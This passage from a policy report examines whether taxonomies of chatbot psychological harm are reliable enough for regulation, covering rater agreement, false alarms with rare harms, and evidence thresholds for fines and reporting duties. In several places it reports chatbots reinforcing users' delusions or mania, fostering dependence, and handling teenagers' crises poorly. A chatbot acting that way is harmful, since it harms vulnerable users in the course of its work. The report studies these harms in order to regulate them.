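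weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance) = 1 − (42 / 112) = 0.63

Unweighted kappa is 0.51. With linear weights, where a two-grade disagreement counts twice as much as a one-grade disagreement, kappa is 0.57. Because the choice of weights affects the result, developers should choose them before seeing the data and report which ones they used.

These figures do not show whether a duty to report severe cases would work. Of the 24 cases that at least one coder called severe, both called only 10 severe. A company that relied on the first coder would report 17 severe cases, and the second coder would confirm 10 of them (59 per cent). With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure runs from 36 to 78 per cent.

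Weighted kappa can improve without making the duty more workable. Suppose the coders get more training and stop disagreeing about which cases are mild and which are moderate. Weighted kappa rises to 0.77, but they still agree on only 10 of the 24 possible severe cases. Developers should therefore calculate agreement separately at any threshold that has legal consequences. They should also test extra cases close to that threshold, since agreement on obviously mild cases is little evidence that coders agree on where "severe" begins.

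Lyu and colleagues' results resemble the invented trial. Their two clinicians gave the same severity grade to 59 of 94 messages and were within one grade on 89. Unweighted kappa was 0.51 and weighted kappa was 0.68. The clinicians also judged whether a reply to each message had to include a crisis resource, such as a helpline number. They disagreed on 14 of the 94, so a company's reply could satisfy one clinician and fail the other on about one message in seven.

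The lowest grades can also be hard to define. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), six experts reviewed the definitions in a five-level scale of user risk. At least five accepted each definition except "Early Signs", which four accepted. The boundary between ordinary distress and the first signs of illness was unclear. The experts judged only the wording, and applying it to real users would probably produce more disagreement.

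The MIT tracker's own trial produced much lower agreement. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) reports that two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently graded ten incidents in ten categories of harm, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.31. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but this is weak reassurance because such a low figure is easy to match. Ten was the original number of categories, so the trial probably did not test psychological harm.

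### Anthropic's severity grades for real conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied severity grades to far more data. They used language models to analyse about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for disempowerment. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their values.

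The researchers graded the potential for each of these three distortions as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also graded four factors that might make disempowerment more likely, including attachment to the AI and reliance on it. For reliance, "mild" includes habitually checking in with the chatbot, "moderate" includes distress when it is unavailable, and "severe" means the user cannot function without it. These definitions come closer to a usable scale for emotional overreliance than anything in the MIT criteria.

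Most of the grades measure risk rather than injury. The most common severe distortion was severe potential for distorted beliefs, found in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). According to the summary of the criteria, this grade covers both a chatbot that confirms a delusion and one that provides fabricated information, which could affect a user very differently.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They consider these figures a likely lower bound because many users never come back to say what happened.

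Actual distortions were more common where the model had given higher grades to factors such as attachment. This is some evidence that the grades are meaningful, but the same model judged both the factors and the distortions from the same conversation. Interviews with users or later health records would be a more independent test.

The human validation was small, with one person grading 50 English-language conversations on all seven measures, for a total of 350 ratings. The researchers drew the conversations from those with user feedback and deliberately included extra ones that an earlier classifier had labelled severe. Claude Opus 4.5, which they used for the main analysis, matched the person's grade exactly in 74.3 per cent of the ratings and was within one grade in 96.3 per cent.

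The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-grade scale a model that called every conversation mild would be within one grade of the human on everything except the severe cases. Neither figure measures how often a person would confirm the model's severe grades, which is what a regulator would most want to know. Because the study used only one human grader, it also can't show whether two people would agree on what "severe" means.

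False alarms could also substantially inflate the published rates. A cheaper model first screened out most of the 1.5 million conversations, and Opus 4.5 graded the remaining 110,000 or so. The published rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs, 0.076 per cent, corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus 4.5 had wrongly given that grade to just 0.5 per cent of the conversations it read, nearly half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. In a separate test, the screening made the opposite error, removing about 12 per cent of the conversations that the full analysis rated moderate or severe on at least one measure.

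To check the severe grade, several people could independently read a few hundred conversations that the model graded moderate or severe, along with a sample of those it graded lower or screened out. Anthropic's privacy rules make this harder, because the researchers did not read users' conversations without permission. The researchers could ask users to donate conversations, then ask the same users what happened afterwards.

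## Deciding which regulatory uses the evidence permits

A category needs more evidence when a mistake would have more serious consequences. If one person has checked a set of severity grades on 50 conversations, a company can reasonably use those grades to decide what to investigate next. But a prosecutor who used them to set fines would probably punish some companies for harms that never happened.

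A simple rule from decision theory makes this more precise. Acting on a flagged case is worthwhile if the probability that the flag is right exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

Suppose showing a helpline number to a user who doesn't need it is one-hundredth as bad as failing to show it to one who does. A chatbot should show the number whenever the probability of a crisis is above 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. If fining an innocent company is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one off, a regulator should be at least 90 per cent sure a company is guilty before fining it. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than false, which amounts to treating the two errors as equally bad.

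### False alarms when a harm is rare

In an invented example, a company runs a classifier on 1,000,000 conversations, of which 0.1 per cent, or 1,000, involve a particular harm. The classifier has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, so it finds 800 of them. Its specificity is 99 per cent, so it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 999,000 conversations, or 9,990. Only 800 of the 10,790 flags (7.4 per cent) are correct. That rate is high enough to justify showing a helpline number but far too low to justify a fine. For 90 per cent of the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.991 per cent.

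AI companies have published similarly low rates. The table applies the same hypothetical classifier to estimates OpenAI published in October 2025 and to a later estimate from Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic.

| What the company estimated | Rate | Right flags per million | False alarms per million | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude conversations showing severe user vulnerability | about 0.33% | 2,667 | 9,967 | 21.1% |
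| Weekly ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200 | 9,985 | 10.7% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users with signs of heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1,200 | 9,985 | 10.7% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560 | 9,993 | 5.3% |
| ChatGPT messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 400 | 9,995 | 3.8% |
| ChatGPT messages with signs of heightened emotional attachment | 0.03% | 240 | 9,997 | 2.3% |

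The Anthropic figure does not show that distress has increased since October 2025, because it covers a different product and counts conversations instead of users or messages. OpenAI's first report on teenage users, from October 2026, doesn't seem to update the estimates either. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an account of the report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives only figures on usage time, such as an average of less than 15 minutes a day.

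All these estimates count signs of distress, whatever their cause. If ChatGPT had contributed to a tenth of the cases of suicidal planning, only about 1 per cent of the flags in that row would identify AI-induced harm.

Human review helps, but one reviewer is not enough. Suppose a reviewer reads all 10,790 flagged conversations in the first example and confirms 90 per cent of the correct flags and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. She passes on 720 real cases and about 500 false ones, so 59 per cent of what she passes on is real. If a second, equally skilled reviewer also has to agree, 648 real cases and 25 false ones remain, and the share of real cases rises to 96 per cent. This assumes the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, but in practice both may well misjudge the same misleading conversation.

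Review is also slow. At ten minutes each, one person would need about a year to review 10,790 conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

A company could avoid most false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, but it would then miss more people in danger. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media, which published the tests, said some accounts had been linked for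 long enough. Whoever is right, a threshold strict enough for fines would miss too many cases to be suitable for telling parents that their child may be suicidal.

### Minimum evidence for each use

The standards in this table are proposals and do not come from any existing law or professional guideline. The uses are listed by how serious a mistake would be, starting with the least serious.

| Use | Reliability | Validity | Separation from existing disorders | Severity |
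|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary incident log | Written definitions, and published counts from two independent coders | Documented cases from at least two kinds of source | A field for earlier illness, drugs and sleep | Facts such as a death or hospital stay, without a grade |
| Mandatory statistics | Kappa of at least 0.4 among new coders, and measured error rates for any software | People in the category are worse off on a measure from outside the chat | Separate totals for people with and without an earlier diagnosis | Published agreement for every grade that has its own total |
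| Product standard | Kappa of at least 0.6 for the chatbot behaviour that the standard restricts | An experiment or product change in which less of the behaviour led to less harm | The effect remains after researchers account for earlier illness | Evidence about the grade of harm that the standard is meant to prevent |
| Penalty or liability based on the category | A second assessor confirms at least 90% of findings | Evidence that chatbots can cause the harm, and an assessment of each case | An assessor with the medical history concludes that existing illness alone does not explain the harm | A second assessor confirms at least 90% of findings at the legal threshold |

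Each reliability figure applies to the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, measured on the kind of cases that staff will handle. For example, if a second assessor confirmed 190 of 200 findings, the interval would run from 91 to 97 per cent, which would pass the test for penalties. The values of 0.4 and 0.6 are conventions taken from the critics in the dispute over DSM-5. An agency that can estimate the consequences of its mistakes should replace them with its own figures.

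A voluntary log can be useful even when raters often disagree, because nobody loses money or treatment over a wrong label. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 across features of the episodes, users' beliefs and the chatbots' behaviour. About 32 per cent of the 185 reports mentioned an earlier mental illness, and 45 per cent involved a suspected first episode of one. People chose whether to report, so these figures can't show how common either group is among chatbot users, but they give researchers good reason to study both.

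The AI Incident Database, a voluntary log, has a similarly modest standard for taxonomies. Its *List of taxonomies* requires each one to be of "sufficient quality and completeness" and leaves its contributors responsible for it. The more detailed *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy*, from May 2025, calls for a documented method and definitions clear enough to settle disputes. It strongly encourages peer review but does not require a test of agreement between coders. That is reasonable for a research archive, but a regulator shouldn't treat a taxonomy's inclusion there as evidence that it is reliable. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, McGregor examined more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies and found that some kinds of incident were structurally ambiguous.

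Mandatory statistics need better evidence because legislators will compare companies and years. They don't require every case to be right, though, since an agency can correct a total if it knows the classifier's error rates:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the invented example, this gives (1.079% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is the true rate. But when a harm is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly distort the result. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1.1 per cent and the company still used 1 per cent in the formula, it would flag 11,789 conversations and estimate a rate of 0.23 per cent, more than twice the true rate. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change its figures. Agencies should therefore begin with deaths and hospital admissions, which they can check against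 records. Hoffmann and Frase expect data on such tangible harms to be more consistent and less noisy than data on intangible ones.

Product standards can restrict what a chatbot does without deciding whether a particular user was harmed. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published tests of 77 model variants with 157 simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for three earlier models. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviours that the tests measured. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory.

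A regulator could set limits on the well-understood behaviours and only monitor the exploratory ones. It would still need evidence from real people that reducing a behaviour reduces harm. Safeguards that are easy to add, such as displaying a helpline number, can go ahead on weaker evidence because a false alarm does little harm.

Penalties need the strongest evidence because accuracy on average doesn't correct a mistake in a particular case. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026) reviews Virginia's SB 796, a bill that would require large operators to report any known death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency linked to their chatbot within 15 days. The state could seek up to $50,000 per violation, with each day of non-compliance counted as a separate violation. An operator that spent 30 days past the deadline disputing whether the warehouse worker's hospital admission was "linked"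 to its chatbot could owe $1.5 million, even though two careful assessors might disagree about whether it was.

The bill would be easier to comply with if operators had to report every such event they know followed recent chatbot use, whatever the cause. An agency can easily verify that an operator failed to file a report or publish a crisis protocol, so it can punish either failure without a validated taxonomy. Courts can also compensate an injured person based on the evidence in that person's case. The 90 per cent standard is meant for rules that treat a case's assigned category as proof of harm or as sufficient grounds for a penalty.

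### The case for acting before validation

By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws. JCOTS recommends that Virginia legislate too, although there is still little evidence of causation. It argues mainly that legislators already tried waiting with social media, and that waiting failed.

For years, social media companies made voluntary commitments to protect children, and journalists and researchers repeatedly found that the safeguards did not work as intended. States began to pass laws specifically about social media only within the last three years. Researchers still disagree about its effect on mental health. A 2019 review of more than 80 reviews and major studies found a small negative correlation with adolescents' well-being, mostly in low-quality research that surveyed people only once. If legislators had required proof of causation, they would not yet have passed these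 laws.

Companies also held much of the data that could have settled the question. Whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits gradually made some of it public, and a case in New Mexico ended in a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about safety. JCOTS quotes the researchers Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who argue that companies in several industries have delayed accountability by exploiting how hard it is to reach scientific answers. If regulators had to validate a taxonomy before they could demand data, companies would benefit from withholding the data needed to validate it.

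Waiting to regulate also harms people. JCOTS cites a study of simulated adolescent health emergencies in which companion chatbots responded appropriately only 22.2 per cent of the time, compared with more than 80 per cent for general-purpose chatbots. Governments have often restricted other unsafe products after documented injuries to individuals, without first proving a population-wide effect. JCOTS therefore recommends crisis protocols, risk assessments, reports of adverse incidents and annual reports of users' complaints. It would review the quality of the data after one year.

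This argument is convincing for reporting duties and inexpensive safeguards, because a company can forward a complaint or publish a crisis protocol before anyone has agreed on the boundary between dependence and isolation. It is much weaker for fines based on the number of dependent users, because the reports are supposed to help establish whether dependence is a valid category. Such fines would also give companies a reason to look less hard for cases, which would make the data less reliable.

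### How a legal category becomes hard to change

Removing a category from a statute usually takes another statute. By then companies have bought software to detect it, lawyers have cited it and parents' groups have campaigned on it. JCOTS names seven states with proposals modelled on California's SB 243, although no company has yet had to file an annual report under that law. Other states may copy the reporting requirement before anyone knows whether the reports are useful.

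The categories in a regulation also determine which harms people learn about. Suppose a law requires companies to count suicidal crises but not social isolation. Researchers will find suicidal crises easier to study, and a legislator who later asks which harm deserves more money will see evidence only for suicidal crises.

How a bill defines the product can also distort the data. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) tracked 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and identified 11 frameworks for defining a chatbot. Some bills define companion chatbots by what a system can do, others by how it behaves, and others by how its maker designs or markets it. A general-purpose assistant that can act as a friend might count under the first definition but not the last. Two states could then publish very different totals for the same product and the same injuries.

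To limit the damage, a legislature can put the duty to report in the statute and let an agency maintain the list of categories. The agency should collect a short description of each case along with its category code, so that researchers can later look for harms the list missed. These descriptions may identify people in crisis, so the agency should store them securely and give researchers only supervised access.

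### Provisional adoption

Psychiatrists can study a category without fully accepting it. The DSM-5 section on conditions for further study gives proposed criteria so that researchers can all test the same definition, but clinicians are not supposed to use those criteria to diagnose patients. A regulator could similarly ask companies to report cases of a provisional harm without allowing that category to be grounds for fines or product bans.

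However, the section sets no deadline for deciding on a condition. Internet gaming disorder entered it in 2013 and was still there when the American Psychiatric Association revised the manual's text in 2022. A chatbot harm could remain provisional for just as long, and companies might prefer that to a decision.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a more precise model in its review of clinical outcome assessments, which measure how a patient feels, functions or survives. FDA's *Clinical Outcome Assessment (COA)* describes qualification as a conclusion that a measure is well defined and reliable, but only within a stated context of use. Developers submit a letter of intent, then a qualification plan and finally a full package of evidence, according to FDA's *Clinical Outcome Assessments (COA) Qualification Program Resources*. A measure with more than one context of use may need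 more than one letter of intent, according to FDA slides.

For a chatbot harm, the approved use might be "annual totals of worsened psychosis among English-speaking adults, coded by trained agency staff from complete chat logs". A company could not cite that approval to defend its totals for Spanish-speaking teenagers, nor could a prosecutor cite it to support a fine. Regulators could also use the letter of intent to check whether the taxonomy's developers had decided on a use before seeing their results. The drawback is that a chatbot may change several times before the three-stage review ends.

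Expiry dates make it easier to remove a category. A provisional category could lapse after three years unless it passed a new trial, so its supporters would have to show that it worked. The duty to report serious incidents should not lapse with the category, because companies would then benefit from delaying the trial.

JCOTS's proposed one-year review is a good time to check whether companies are filing usable reports, but it is probably too early to judge rare harms. If an agency received 30 cases in a year and a second assessor confirmed 24 of them, the 95 per cent interval for the confirmation rate would run from 63 to 90 per cent, which is too wide to show clearly whether the category passes. It would be better to retest reliability once the agency has, say, 200 cases or at the three-year limit, whichever comes first.

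The best arrangement combines these models: an agency would approve each category for a named use, collect data on it provisionally, and let the approval expire if nobody retested the category. This costs more than copying a list into a statute, but a small agency could start with three or four serious harms.

### Who should run the trial

Companies have the conversations and engineers needed to validate a taxonomy, but they also have an interest in the result. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports Rumman Chowdhury's objection to the usual practice, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A company could favour a narrow definition of dependence to reduce the number of cases it must report. Conflicts of interest also affect the taxonomy's developers, whose reputations may depend on its adoption, and consultants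 who hope to sell audits based on it.

The trial therefore needs a team that neither wrote the codebook nor works for an affected company. The regulator should approve the plan, and the team should be free to publish without a company's permission. Companies can supply data and correct factual errors, but they shouldn't choose the cases.

Transluce's work shows how much of this is already possible. It made its simulated users more realistic using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use their chatbots for mental health support. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to compare their consumer apps with the versions that developers use. Transluce published a template of its agreements with the companies, a disclosure about its independence, and more than 50,000 transcripts, so outsiders can check both the scoring and the conditions of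 access. Transluce still depended on the companies' cooperation, which a regulator could replace with a legal right of access.

A team's funding can compromise it even when its contract looks independent. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Pooling makes an assessor less dependent on any single company, though the assessor could still worry about offending the industry. A compulsory fee that the regulator collects and distributes would be safer.

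Trials in several countries would also show whether a codebook works outside the culture that produced it. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members, including Japan, Kenya, France and the United States, develop shared approaches to evaluating AI. Such a network could give coders in each country the same codebook, along with local cases, and compare the results.

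### Retesting and version numbers

Even a sound trial can become outdated when models change. Transluce found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model responded to a user's situation as a practical task, for instance by helping with a story that seemed to be about the user's own death. Coders trained on openly encouraging replies from 2024 might miss these cases. An agency should retest the relevant categories whenever a sample of new conversations contains behaviour the codebook's examples don't cover.

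Each category needs separate tests for different languages and user groups. A literal translation of "I can't live without you" could indicate dependence in one language and be an ordinary compliment in another. Teenagers may joke about death in ways that adult coders misread. If a category has passed only with English-speaking adults, the agency can run a smaller trial before extending the rule, with at least two native speakers of the new language or with coders who work with teenagers.

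Changes in who supplies the data can also look like changes in harm. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in conversations with user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They could not tell whether the models were responsible, because different kinds of people may have started giving feedback. An agency should keep the same sampling method from year to year or, if it changes methods, run the old and new ones side by side for a while.

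Version numbers help separate real trends from changes in measurement. Every published total should come with the version numbers of the codebook, the LLM judge and its instructions, and the chatbot. When the codebook changes, coders should classify a sample of old cases under both versions.

Suppose an agency counts 400 cases of emotional overreliance in 2027 with version 1 and 520 in 2028 with version 2. Coders then apply both versions to a random sample of conversations from 2027 and find 130 cases with version 2 for every 100 with version 1. The 2027 total would have been about 520 under version 2, so the new definition accounts for the entire apparent rise of 30 per cent. The agency should publish both series for the year it switches versions, with a confidence interval for the conversion ratio.

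Language models make it cheaper to reclassify the whole archive, which Mylius gives as one motivation for his classification tool. But a model can't recover details that nobody recorded. If version 2 of the taxonomy depends on whether a user had stopped seeing friends, and the 2027 reports contain only a code and a date, the agency has to start a new data series.

### A checklist for regulators

| Question | If the answer is no |
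|---|---|
| Has the agency named the decision that the category will inform, and estimated what each kind of mistake would cost? | Postpone adoption |
| Does the category name an outcome, with separate fields for the chatbot's behaviour, attribution and severity? | Return it to the developers |
| Did people with no stake in the result run the trial? | Limit the category to voluntary logs until an independent team repeats it |
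| Did they publish their thresholds before collecting data, and every result afterwards? | Treat the results as exploratory |
| Did new coders reach the threshold on the kind of cases that staff will handle? | Revise the codebook and test it on fresh cases |
| At the expected base rate, are enough flags right for the intended use? | Add independent reviewers, or publish only corrected totals |
| Does evidence from outside the chat show that people in the category are worse off? | Collect reports, but do not call the totals injuries |
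| Can assessors rule out existing illness as the whole explanation? | Record the attribution as "possible" and impose no penalty for the harm |
| Do coders agree at each severity grade that has legal consequences? | Tie the duty to an event that staff can verify, such as a hospital admission |
| Did the trial cover the languages, ages and products in the rule? | Restrict the rule to those that it covered |
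| Is there a date for the next test, and does somebody have the power to remove the category? | Approve it only with an expiry date |
| Do the records contain enough detail for coders to apply a future version? | Require fuller records before collection starts |
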